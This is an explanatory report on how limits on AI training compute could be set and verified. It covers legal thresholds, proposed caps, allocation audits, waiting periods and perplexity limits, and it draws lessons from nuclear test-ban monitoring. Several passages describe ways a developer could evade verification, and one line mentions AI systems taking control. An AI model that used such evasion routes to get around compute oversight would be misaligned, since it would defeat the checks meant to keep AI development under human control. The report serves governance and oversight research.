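# Verifying limits on AI training compute through staged milestones

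## Training compute, the limits proposed for it and what verification means

Compute verification means checking, from outside, how much computation an AI developer uses and for what purpose. Most attention goes to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Laws in Europe and the United States already impose duties based on that number, and some proposals for international agreements would cap it. A cap is worth little if nobody can check compliance, and the methods for doing so are new. People working on the problem have therefore proposed dated schedules that move from small demonstrations to pilots and then to routine use in ordinary working data centres.

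### Training runs, chips and operations

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training sets the values of these parameters. A computer passes data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is this whole process, from the starting values to a usable model.

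Nearly all of the work in training a model is multiplying and adding. AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do vast numbers of these calculations at once, far faster than an ordinary processor could. A data centre houses the chips and supplies the electricity, cooling and fast cabling that let many of them work on one model together. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) put the number of chips used for a leading model at the time in the tens of thousands.

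Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. FLOP are easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has covered and FLOP per second to its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, now an old chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. The true times would be longer, because real workloads achieve only a share of a chip's maximum speed (their utilisation). Counting operations, rather than chips or hours, is attractive because the total is the same whether a developer runs a few chips for a long time or many for a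 short one.

In pre-training, a model gains general knowledge from a very large and varied body of data. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, more specific data sets. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. One request takes very little compute compared with a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that for a system with hundreds of millions of users, the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning also involves inference, since the model has to produce attempts before anyone can score them. Training and inference can run on the same chips,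 so a busy data centre does not prove that training is taking place.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training towards a compute limit, not post-training. They report that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Fine-tuning is also inconvenient to measure because developers repeat it many times on the same model, often at other companies. Legislators, however, have included post-training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards one cumulative total. California's SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, also counts reinforcement learning and any other material modification by the developer.

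The legislators' choice now looks better, because Heim and Koessler's percentages date from before developers began training models extensively with reinforcement learning. But it makes checking harder, because the total includes work that a developer may spread over many months and several data centres. In Europe it also includes the inference used to produce synthetic data, which is data generated by one model to train another.

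### Why regulators settled on compute

Regulators would ideally measure how dangerous a model is instead of regulating hardware, but nobody can yet do that reliably. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models. Compute is easier to track because advanced models need a great deal of it, and the chips sit in large clusters that are hard to hide. Governments can also restrict the movement of chips, which they cannot do with data or algorithms that anyone can copy. The supply of chips is concentrated too. According to the Board, a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

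Training compute also gives some indication of a model's capability and risk. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relationships showing that a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls as training compute increases. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these links is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Capability can jump suddenly even when loss falls smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator could not have predicted that point from the decline in loss.

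Another advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it from the model's design and the amount of data before the run begins, whereas a test of capabilities needs a model to test. The EU relies on this in requiring a provider to notify the AI Office within two weeks of it becoming known that a model will cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the relevant passage, explains that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance. A high threshold also leaves universities and small firms alone, at least until prices fall. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at roughly $70 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental.

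### What the number misses

The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that, as algorithms improve, it covers fewer of the models its drafters had in mind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which improvements to language-model algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a level of performance that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 6 × 10^24 at the end, which is below even the European threshold.

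Gains after pre-training cause a related problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model by up to as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The newer laws add post-training operations to the total, but this only partly helps, because the gain can be equivalent to much more compute than the techniques use.

Heim and Koessler answer the first point by arguing that compute is hard to game, because with a given algorithm, a developer who cuts compute also cuts capability. They treat algorithmic progress as ordinary progress rather than evasion, and say regulators can update the threshold as it happens. They also want compute to serve only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, with tests of what those models can do determining the safeguards. This answer seems right for a filter but is less reassuring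 for a cap, which is meant to hold capability down. If better algorithms raise capability under the cap, the agreement might fail to do what its parties wanted even if a verifier confirmed every compute figure.

### The thresholds now in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The first one in force anywhere came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a reporting requirement at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The remaining thresholds were set in Europe and by individual US states.

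The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission can also classify a model this way on other grounds, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

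Since January 2026, California's law has applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Any developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

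New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same threshold and revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. It allows only 72 hours for incident reports and requires large developers to register with the state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states count integer and floating-point operations, while the European text counts only floating-point operations. The difference would matter if developers moved their training to integer arithmetic.

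None of these laws forbids anyone to train a model of any size. They are triggers for duties.

These thresholds are fixed, but training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At fourfold a year, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds closes in about 20 months, and a developer who trained at 10^26 in late 2024 would have reached about 1.6 × 10^27 by late 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the cost of training or a shortage of chips may have slowed the trend. There is firmer evidence that the leading companies have passed the American threshold. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers who must register in New York, and the requirement applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26.

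The state laws do little to make public how far developers exceed the compute threshold. SB 53 requires a transparency report to include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. In practice, the developer calculates the compute figure that determines whether the law applies, and the National Law Review advises companies to prepare a memorandum that records their "computing assumptions".

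### What verification adds

Reporting is a developer's own declaration, for example that a model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Verification is someone else establishing whether the declaration is true, from evidence that the developer could not easily fake. Monitoring, the continuous collection of observations such as power use or chip deliveries, may supply some of that evidence, but someone must still compare the observations with the declaration. Enforcement is the response to a false declaration, such as a fine or, between states, the end of an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and holds that self-reporting does not replace it.

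Within one country, reporting requirements backed by penalties may be enough. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, argued in August 2026 that domestic enforcement may need no new technology, because the threat of legal action secures much of the compliance. Rival states have no court that both would obey. IFP argued that to reach a reliable agreement today, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. In California, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from January 2027. Among other factors, it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

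Researchers call the party whose compute use is in question the "prover" and the party that checks it the "verifier". The name "prover" fits because an honest developer wants rivals to believe that it has kept its word. The developer also wants to keep some information secret, including the model, the training data and perhaps the location and capacity of its data centres. A good scheme gives the verifier confidence in the developer's claim while revealing as little else as possible.

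Any such scheme has to establish whether the prover's declarations are true and whether anything is undeclared. The verifier can use records, measurements and repeat calculations to check declared workloads, which are the computing jobs that the prover has reported. But these checks prove little unless the verifier can also tell whether anything is undeclared. A developer could truthfully declare one run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and carry out a far larger one in a building the verifier doesn't know about, or on chips it rents abroad, a workaround the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions. According to IFP, technical verification works only if each side is highly confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. Much of the evidence for that must come from outside the prover's declarations, for example from satellite images and the supply chain for chips.

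### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at the start, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 within weeks. The signatories believe that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, since competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, records that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. IFP found that the letter offered little specific justification for its claims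 but still thought preparation was warranted, partly because without better verification technology a policy of "pacing" could turn out to mean a pause.

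## What a compute target limits, and how a yearly schedule is set

Slowing AI development requires a limit, not just a threshold that triggers duties, and proposals differ in what they would limit. A fixed cap sets the most compute that anyone may use for a single training run. A rising cap raises that maximum by a set percentage each year. A speed cap limits how many operations per second a cluster (a group of chips wired together) can perform, whatever the chips are doing. An allocation rule prescribes how a developer divides its compute, for example between serving customers and research, without limiting the total. Two proposals from November 2026 contain no compute figure, though checking compliance with them would still depend on monitoring the chips.

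### Caps on training runs and on clusters

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their enforcement. Only four, all from 2025, give numbers. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues designed a "pause button" for AI development. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence; MIRI has also published a staged plan. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Most of these proposals set one level for an outright ban and a lower one at which licensing or monitoring begins.

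| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on clusters faster than | Licensing or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP of post-training | no figure | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP per second |
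| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second |

The loosest ban allows a thousand times as much compute as the strictest. MIRI's limit is a tenth of the European reporting threshold, so it would forbid new models of a size that developers passed years ago. Without its separate limit on post-training, a developer could take an existing large model and keep improving it with reinforcement learning. Even the loosest ban may already restrict the largest runs, which the earlier extrapolation puts at about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2026.

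Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so Aguirre's speed cap corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s and the cap in *A Narrow Path* to 10,000. Running at full speed, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would need 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at the *Narrow Path* limit would need more than three years. This delay is the main benefit of a speed cap, because it gives the verifier months or years to notice if a developer uses a permitted cluster to break the agreement.

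Checking a cap on a training run requires knowing which jobs ran, on how many chips, for how long and at what utilisation, and whether several jobs added to the same model. Checking a speed cap requires less information. An outsider would have to count the chips, identify their type and establish which of them are connected, none of which reveals the developer's models or data. The main weakness is in deciding which chips count as connected. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that low-bandwidth training methods let developers spread a run over smaller or more distant sites. A developer might then keep every cluster under the speed cap and still carry out a run far above the cap on training runs.

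### A limit that grows by 58% a year

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a proposal circulated for a limit that would rise on a fixed schedule. Humanity as a whole would hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. The model was the 2°C limit in the Paris climate agreement. Supporters of the AI target hoped that it too would give governments, companies and individuals one measurable number to work towards before they had agreed on any particular policy. The proposal left open exactly how to measure a training run, but suggested counting every operation since the model's parameters received their starting values, which would include later fine-tuning. In any given year, every new model would have to stay under this limit:

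log10(FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The formula sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP for 2022 and adds 0.2 to the exponent each year, so the limit grows by about 58% a year. At that rate it doubles about every 18 months and increases tenfold every five years. Training compute actually grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. That is 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, at least three times the proposed 0.2.

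To find when the schedule would admit a run of a given size, one turns the formula round:

year = 2022 + (log10(FLOP) − 24) / 0.2

A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, has a logarithm of 25.3. The formula gives 2028.5, so with limits set year by year, the run is first allowed in 2029. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP has a logarithm of 26.7. The formula gives 2035.5, so that run is first allowed in 2036.

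| Year | Limit in FLOP | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10^24 | MIRI's proposed ban |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 | below every threshold now in law |
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^25 | the EU's threshold |
| 2029 | 2.5 × 10^25 | first year with room for a 2 × 10^25 run |
| 2032 | 1.0 × 10^26 | the Californian and New York threshold |
| 2036 | 6.3 × 10^26 | first year with room for a 5 × 10^26 run |

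When the proposal appeared, it was in effect a ban on models as large as GPT-4 for about six years. It would be far stricter if adopted unchanged in late 2026, because runs at the extrapolated 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP are about 250 times over the limit and would not fit under it until around 2038. The comparison with climate policy is loose, because the 2°C limit is fixed while the compute limit keeps rising. Critics who wanted a moratorium asked why it should rise at all. The best argument for letting it rise is probably that companies and governments may accept a slower increase more readily than a halt.

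### Latecomers and idle chips

A schedule that starts in the past favours anyone who exceeded its limits before they applied. OpenAI would have kept GPT-4, while every government or company without a model of that size would have had to wait until 2029 to build one. Critics compared this with nuclear non-proliferation, where the states that already had weapons were powerful enough to make the others accept the arrangement. Owning a large language model gives a company no such power. Defenders replied that the number was a target rather than a law, and that the 2°C limit had helped countries coordinate despite similar unfairness. That argument may be enough for a target, but a verifier has to know which existing models are exempt and whether their owners may continue training them.

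One fix is to start the limit at the present frontier. If it began at 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and rose by 58% a year, it would reach about 10^28 in 2030, about a fortieth of the 4 × 10^29 that training runs would reach if growth continued at fourfold a year. Latecomers would have room to catch up, but the schedule would not reduce compute below today's level.

Idle chips are a harder problem to solve. If the limit on a training run rises more slowly than the stock of chips, a gap opens between the largest run the rules permit and the largest the chips could perform. This gap is usually called a compute overhang. The wider it is, the more easily one party can break out of the agreement and overtake everyone else. For example, 100,000 H100s working at 40% utilisation would reach the 2026 limit of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in under two days, and in three months they could carry out a run about fifty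 times the limit.

The gap comes from spending, as AI takes a growing share of the world's computers. Better chips alone would not open it, because the number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years, or grown about 41% a year, which is slower than the limit rises. One suggestion was therefore to let the limit rise a little faster than hardware improves, so that the overhang closes gradually. Another was to accept the overhang, on the grounds that stopping defectors might be easier than learning to control very capable AI at short notice. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a set of proposals in August 2026 called *How to pace the US frontier*. It treats idle compute as a danger mainly for international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse. For that case the group has suggested "mutually assured compute destruction",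 to keep the parties from racing ahead on the accumulated chips.

None of these replies solves the verification problem. If a violation takes two days, inspectors who visit monthly can only discover it afterwards. A low cap on training runs therefore needs either continuous monitoring or a speed cap alongside it.

### Better algorithms and "effective" compute

Better algorithms loosen any limit set in FLOP. The usual correction is to measure effective compute, which is the number of operations performed multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a developer needs only a quarter of the compute that 2022 methods would have needed for the same performance, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25.

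Correcting for algorithmic progress changes the 2023 proposal a great deal. If algorithmic gains are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, as estimated earlier, they add 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Together with the 0.2 the proposal permits, effective compute would grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude, or fourfold, each year, which is as fast as raw compute was growing without a limit. To hold growth in effective compute to 58% a year, the limit in actual FLOP would have to fall by about 37% a year, from 10^24 in 2022 to 1.6 × 10^23 in 2026. The nine-month figure is only an estimate, but even much slower algorithmic progress would offset a good part of the limit's effect.

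Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that thresholds must come down over time to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds are lowered, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

Writing the limit in effective compute would avoid repeated amendments, but it would be much harder to verify. A verifier can calculate raw compute from the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and how long they ran. Effective compute also depends on the efficiency of the training method and the data, which developers guard closely. To measure that efficiency, a verifier would have to train models with the old and new methods at several sizes and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. The answer would vary with the test data and the size of the models, so the parties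 could disagree in good faith. A developer could also conceal a better algorithm, which would not show up in chip counts or electricity bills.

A compromise from the discussion of the 2023 proposal looks more practical. It keeps the limit in ordinary FLOP, and the parties periodically revise that limit using a basket of capability tests, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods. Developers might then concentrate on skills outside the basket, so someone would have to keep the tests up to date. But the verifier would still count operations day to day, and the parties would argue about algorithms only when revising the limit.

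### Rules for dividing up compute

The AI Futures Project's August proposal limits research instead of individual training runs. A developer in the United States would have to use at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, which includes training, experiments and using AI systems as researchers. In the group's example, these shares take effect at "Automated Coder", the point when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause.

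Unlike a cap on training runs, such a rule also slows the search for better algorithms, because experiments count towards the 5%. It is weaker in another respect, because the permitted amount grows with the developer's fleet. If a developer's total compute doubled every year, the permitted 5% would match its entire original fleet after a little over four years.

Auditors would need access like that of trusted employees. They would have to confirm that inference for customers really is for customers. This is hard because a developer could have an outside firm use its model to generate training data and send the data back, or could train on the logs of ordinary customers' requests. AI Futures Project would have developers agree to do neither and auditors check that they comply. It relies on publication to deter companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research. Most research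 probably improves both safety and capability, and a regulator would struggle to separate them, but a company that published its capabilities research would fund all of it while its competitors shared the benefit. The group would begin with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules worked.

In November two of the group's researchers turned this into a single cap on capabilities research, combined with audited disclosures of how each company uses its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company logs every workload with its type, user, model, data and GPU-hours. The auditor also has to weight the hours by type of chip, because newer chips do more work per hour. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while serving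 customers rises from 19% to 51%.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic auditing method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a developer reporting 15% might be using 21%, which seems tolerable. The August proposal leaves only 5% for capabilities, so the possible error would be larger than the limit itself. In the post announcing the scheme, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

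### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and Mynavi News reports that the responsible agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

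The waiting period doesn't limit a model's size or the compute spent on it, and its modelled effect is modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days. Research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. In August the group had suggested a much longer waiting period of about nine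 months.

An outsider would have to establish when training ended, which models the company's researchers and automated systems were using, and for what purpose, all of which are open to dispute. Anthropic's commitment applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). A developer that improves a model in many small steps might claim that no single step qualifies. Lifland assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, but calls this assumption generous. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that the company itself decides what counts as such work.

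Independent evaluators inside the company could examine its usage logs, but they would need wide access. The companies have not yet given evaluators all the access they promised, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Even complete logs would cover only the chips that produce them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could do the forbidden research on compute that nobody effectively monitors. He therefore considers verified accounts of compute use necessary for nearly any restriction on AI research short of shutting down the chips, including rules about when a company may use a model.

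### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's preferred measure is how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case in November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models handle text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. A pre-trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Over N tokens of text that the model has not seen in training,

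log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability given to each actual token)

A perfect predictor would score zero. On OpenAI's internal codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce important new results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain score until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders endorsed perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for such thresholds, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

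The advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that the score reflects better pre-training algorithms, so nobody has to estimate effective compute. However, the score does not reflect gains from post-training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. A perplexity limit would not have captured this progress, whereas a compute cap that includes post-training would at least have counted the operations. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, as well as that nobody knows the lowest achievable score and that small improvements may mean larger gains in ability as models approach it.

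To check a score, an outsider would need access to the pre-trained model, before the company adapts it for customers, and would have to run it on a secret test set. If a developer had trained on the test text, its score would be misleadingly low. This would put an honest developer at a disadvantage and leave the verifier unable to tell a real breach from a contaminated test. The scores must also be comparable. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so the verifier would have to calculate the error per character or byte rather than per token. Scores also depend on the test text, since a model trained mostly on code will do better on code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has said different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki thinks the industry can find comparable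 measures, but he has named neither a first limit nor a date for one.

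## How staged schedules work, from first demonstration to routine use

Every limit described so far would need equipment, procedures and inspectors that hardly exist yet. A staged schedule is a plan for creating them. It divides the work into stages, each with its own duties. Each stage ends with at least one milestone, which is a result due by a set date, with a test to show whether it has been achieved. Governments have used such schedules for decades in arms control and environmental law, with mixed results.

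### Four stages

A laboratory demonstration shows that a method can work. For example, engineers could fit a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, to a small cluster of their own. They could then run a training job of known size and compare the tap's records with that size. They would learn how accurate the method is under good conditions and roughly what it costs.

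In a pilot, engineers install the same tap in a working data centre whose operator has volunteered. They find out whether the tap slows the traffic, how often it breaks down, and whether its records reveal anything the developer wants to keep secret. A developer that fails the check can continue training, because the pilot tests only the tap.

In limited operation, a small group of developers or data centres must declare their workloads, and a failed check has consequences, such as a fine or a halt to the run. This gives participants their first reason to cheat, so the verifier learns how well the method holds up against people who want it to fail. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes ways to make the start easier. A party could hand over commitments, which are short cryptographic fingerprints of its records, and reveal the records only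 after a delay that shortens as the agreement matures. The delay means that a false declaration may go unnoticed until much later. A party could also exempt a few sites or workloads at first, and a neutral body could carry out inspections until rivals are ready to admit each other's inspectors.

In routine use, verification runs continuously at ordinary working data centres, without special arrangements for each check. The verifier still has to learn about new chips and training methods as they arrive.

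| Stage | Who is bound | What must be true before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Nobody outside the project | The method gives the right answer on known workloads, and outsiders have reproduced the result |
| Pilot on working equipment | Volunteers, by contract, for the length of the trial | The method runs for months at a tolerable cost, reveals no more than the parties agreed, and has survived a red team (independent specialists hired to defeat it) |
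| Limited operation with real duties | A named group of developers or data centres, with penalties | The parties have settled real disputes, there are enough devices and inspectors for everyone else, and the verifier can account for chips outside the group |
| Routine use | Everyone to whom the limit applies | Nothing follows, but the verifier repeats the tests whenever the hardware changes |

A pilot differs from limited operation in that a developer that fails faces no consequences, so even a trial in a hundred data centres can be a pilot.

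### Twenty years of seismic trials

The system for detecting nuclear explosions went through these stages more thoroughly than most. An underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record the waves. At a conference of experts in Geneva in 1958, the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land. Console (2025) recalls in *The GSE Story* that nobody built it. The experts also disagreed on how many ambiguous events inspectors would have to visit each year, with the Soviets estimating 20 and the Americans 100.

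In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts, after two Swedish researchers had concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. The group began work in 1978 using existing methods. Analysts at each station read arrival times and amplitudes off the seismograms by eye, and national centres sent the figures by telex over the World Meteorological Organization's network. The group ran a global test with the same kind of summary data in 1984, and a second in 1991 that added the recorded waveforms, which required far more transmission capacity.

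The third test, a full pilot, ran from January 1995 to February 2000. All data went to a single prototype data centre, whereas the earlier tests had used up to four in different countries. After a year, 45 countries were supplying data from 127 stations, according to *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a review by NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that took part. NORSAR credited the small preparatory trials for much of this success, but it also listed faults. The data centre needed duplicates of its key equipment to reach the required reliability of 99%, some communication links were inadequate, and the network needed much more calibration before it could locate events as precisely as planned on every continent.

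Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty while the pilot was running, and it opened for signature on 24 September 1996, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017). Two months later the signatories created a commission whose main tasks, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, include building the permanent verification system before the treaty takes effect. NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* reports that about 90% of the system's 337 facilities are in place and that it detected all six North Korean tests. Verification has reached something close to routine use, but the treaty has never entered into force because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

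### What early stages are supposed to achieve

The case for staging depends on early stages costing little, revealing errors while the stakes are low, creating suppliers and trained inspectors, and making later promises credible.

The seismic group's first trials were cheap because they used existing stations and a weather service's telex lines. By the third test they were no longer cheap, and NORSAR describes a long and considerable effort just to put the infrastructure in place. The delay matters more than the expense, because the activity that a limit is meant to stop usually continues in the meantime. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) counts about 220 American and 278 Soviet underground explosions in the 14 years from 1976.

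Advance notice of a limit can even increase the activity being limited. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons but took effect only in 1976. The Americans used the interval to test new warheads at two to seven times the limit and assumed the Soviets had done the same. A developer with two years' notice of a compute cap could train its largest models before the cap applied.

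The premise about errors has better support, but with a serious gap. The seismic tests mainly used natural earthquakes, so they didn't show how well the methods work when a state tries to hide an explosion. A state might muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity, or disguise it as a mining blast. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, examined these tactics in the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 report on seismic verification. Without evasion, a network outside the Soviet Union could identify explosions of about 1 kiloton. Allowing for evasion, nearly all experts agreed only that it could monitor tests above 10 kilotons. Compute verification methods shown to work with an honest prover may be overrated by a similar margin, so the pilot stage needs a red team.

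Trials seem to create suppliers and trained people. According to NORSAR, the 1995 test prompted countries to install high-quality equipment, and working at the data centre trained an international staff. But recruiting countries was harder and took much longer than the organisers expected, and many joined only with money or technical help from another government. NORSAR also urged governments to keep the main parts of the test running until the permanent system took over. A compute pilot that ends with a report and no further funding would probably lose its engineers to AI companies within months.

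Credibility is harder to judge. Two nuclear explosions in 1988 provide the closest thing to a test of it.

### Waiting for a result: the Joint Verification Experiment

A schedule can move to its next stage on a set date or once someone has demonstrated a required result. Waiting for results seems safer because nobody relies on a method before it works, but it can stall the schedule, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows.

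The United States estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. Officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that if a bomb's true yield was 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300. Part of the error was a consistent overestimate. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so an identical explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger from a distance. In 1965 the formula derived from Nevada tests gave 300 kilotons for an American test in Alaska whose real yield was 80. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force conceded that the figures needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

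Each side could have removed most of this error by telling the other the true yields of a few explosions. The treaty provided for this exchange, but only after both sides had ratified it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported that the US administration refused to ratify unless verification improved, which delayed the data exchange that would have helped to improve it.

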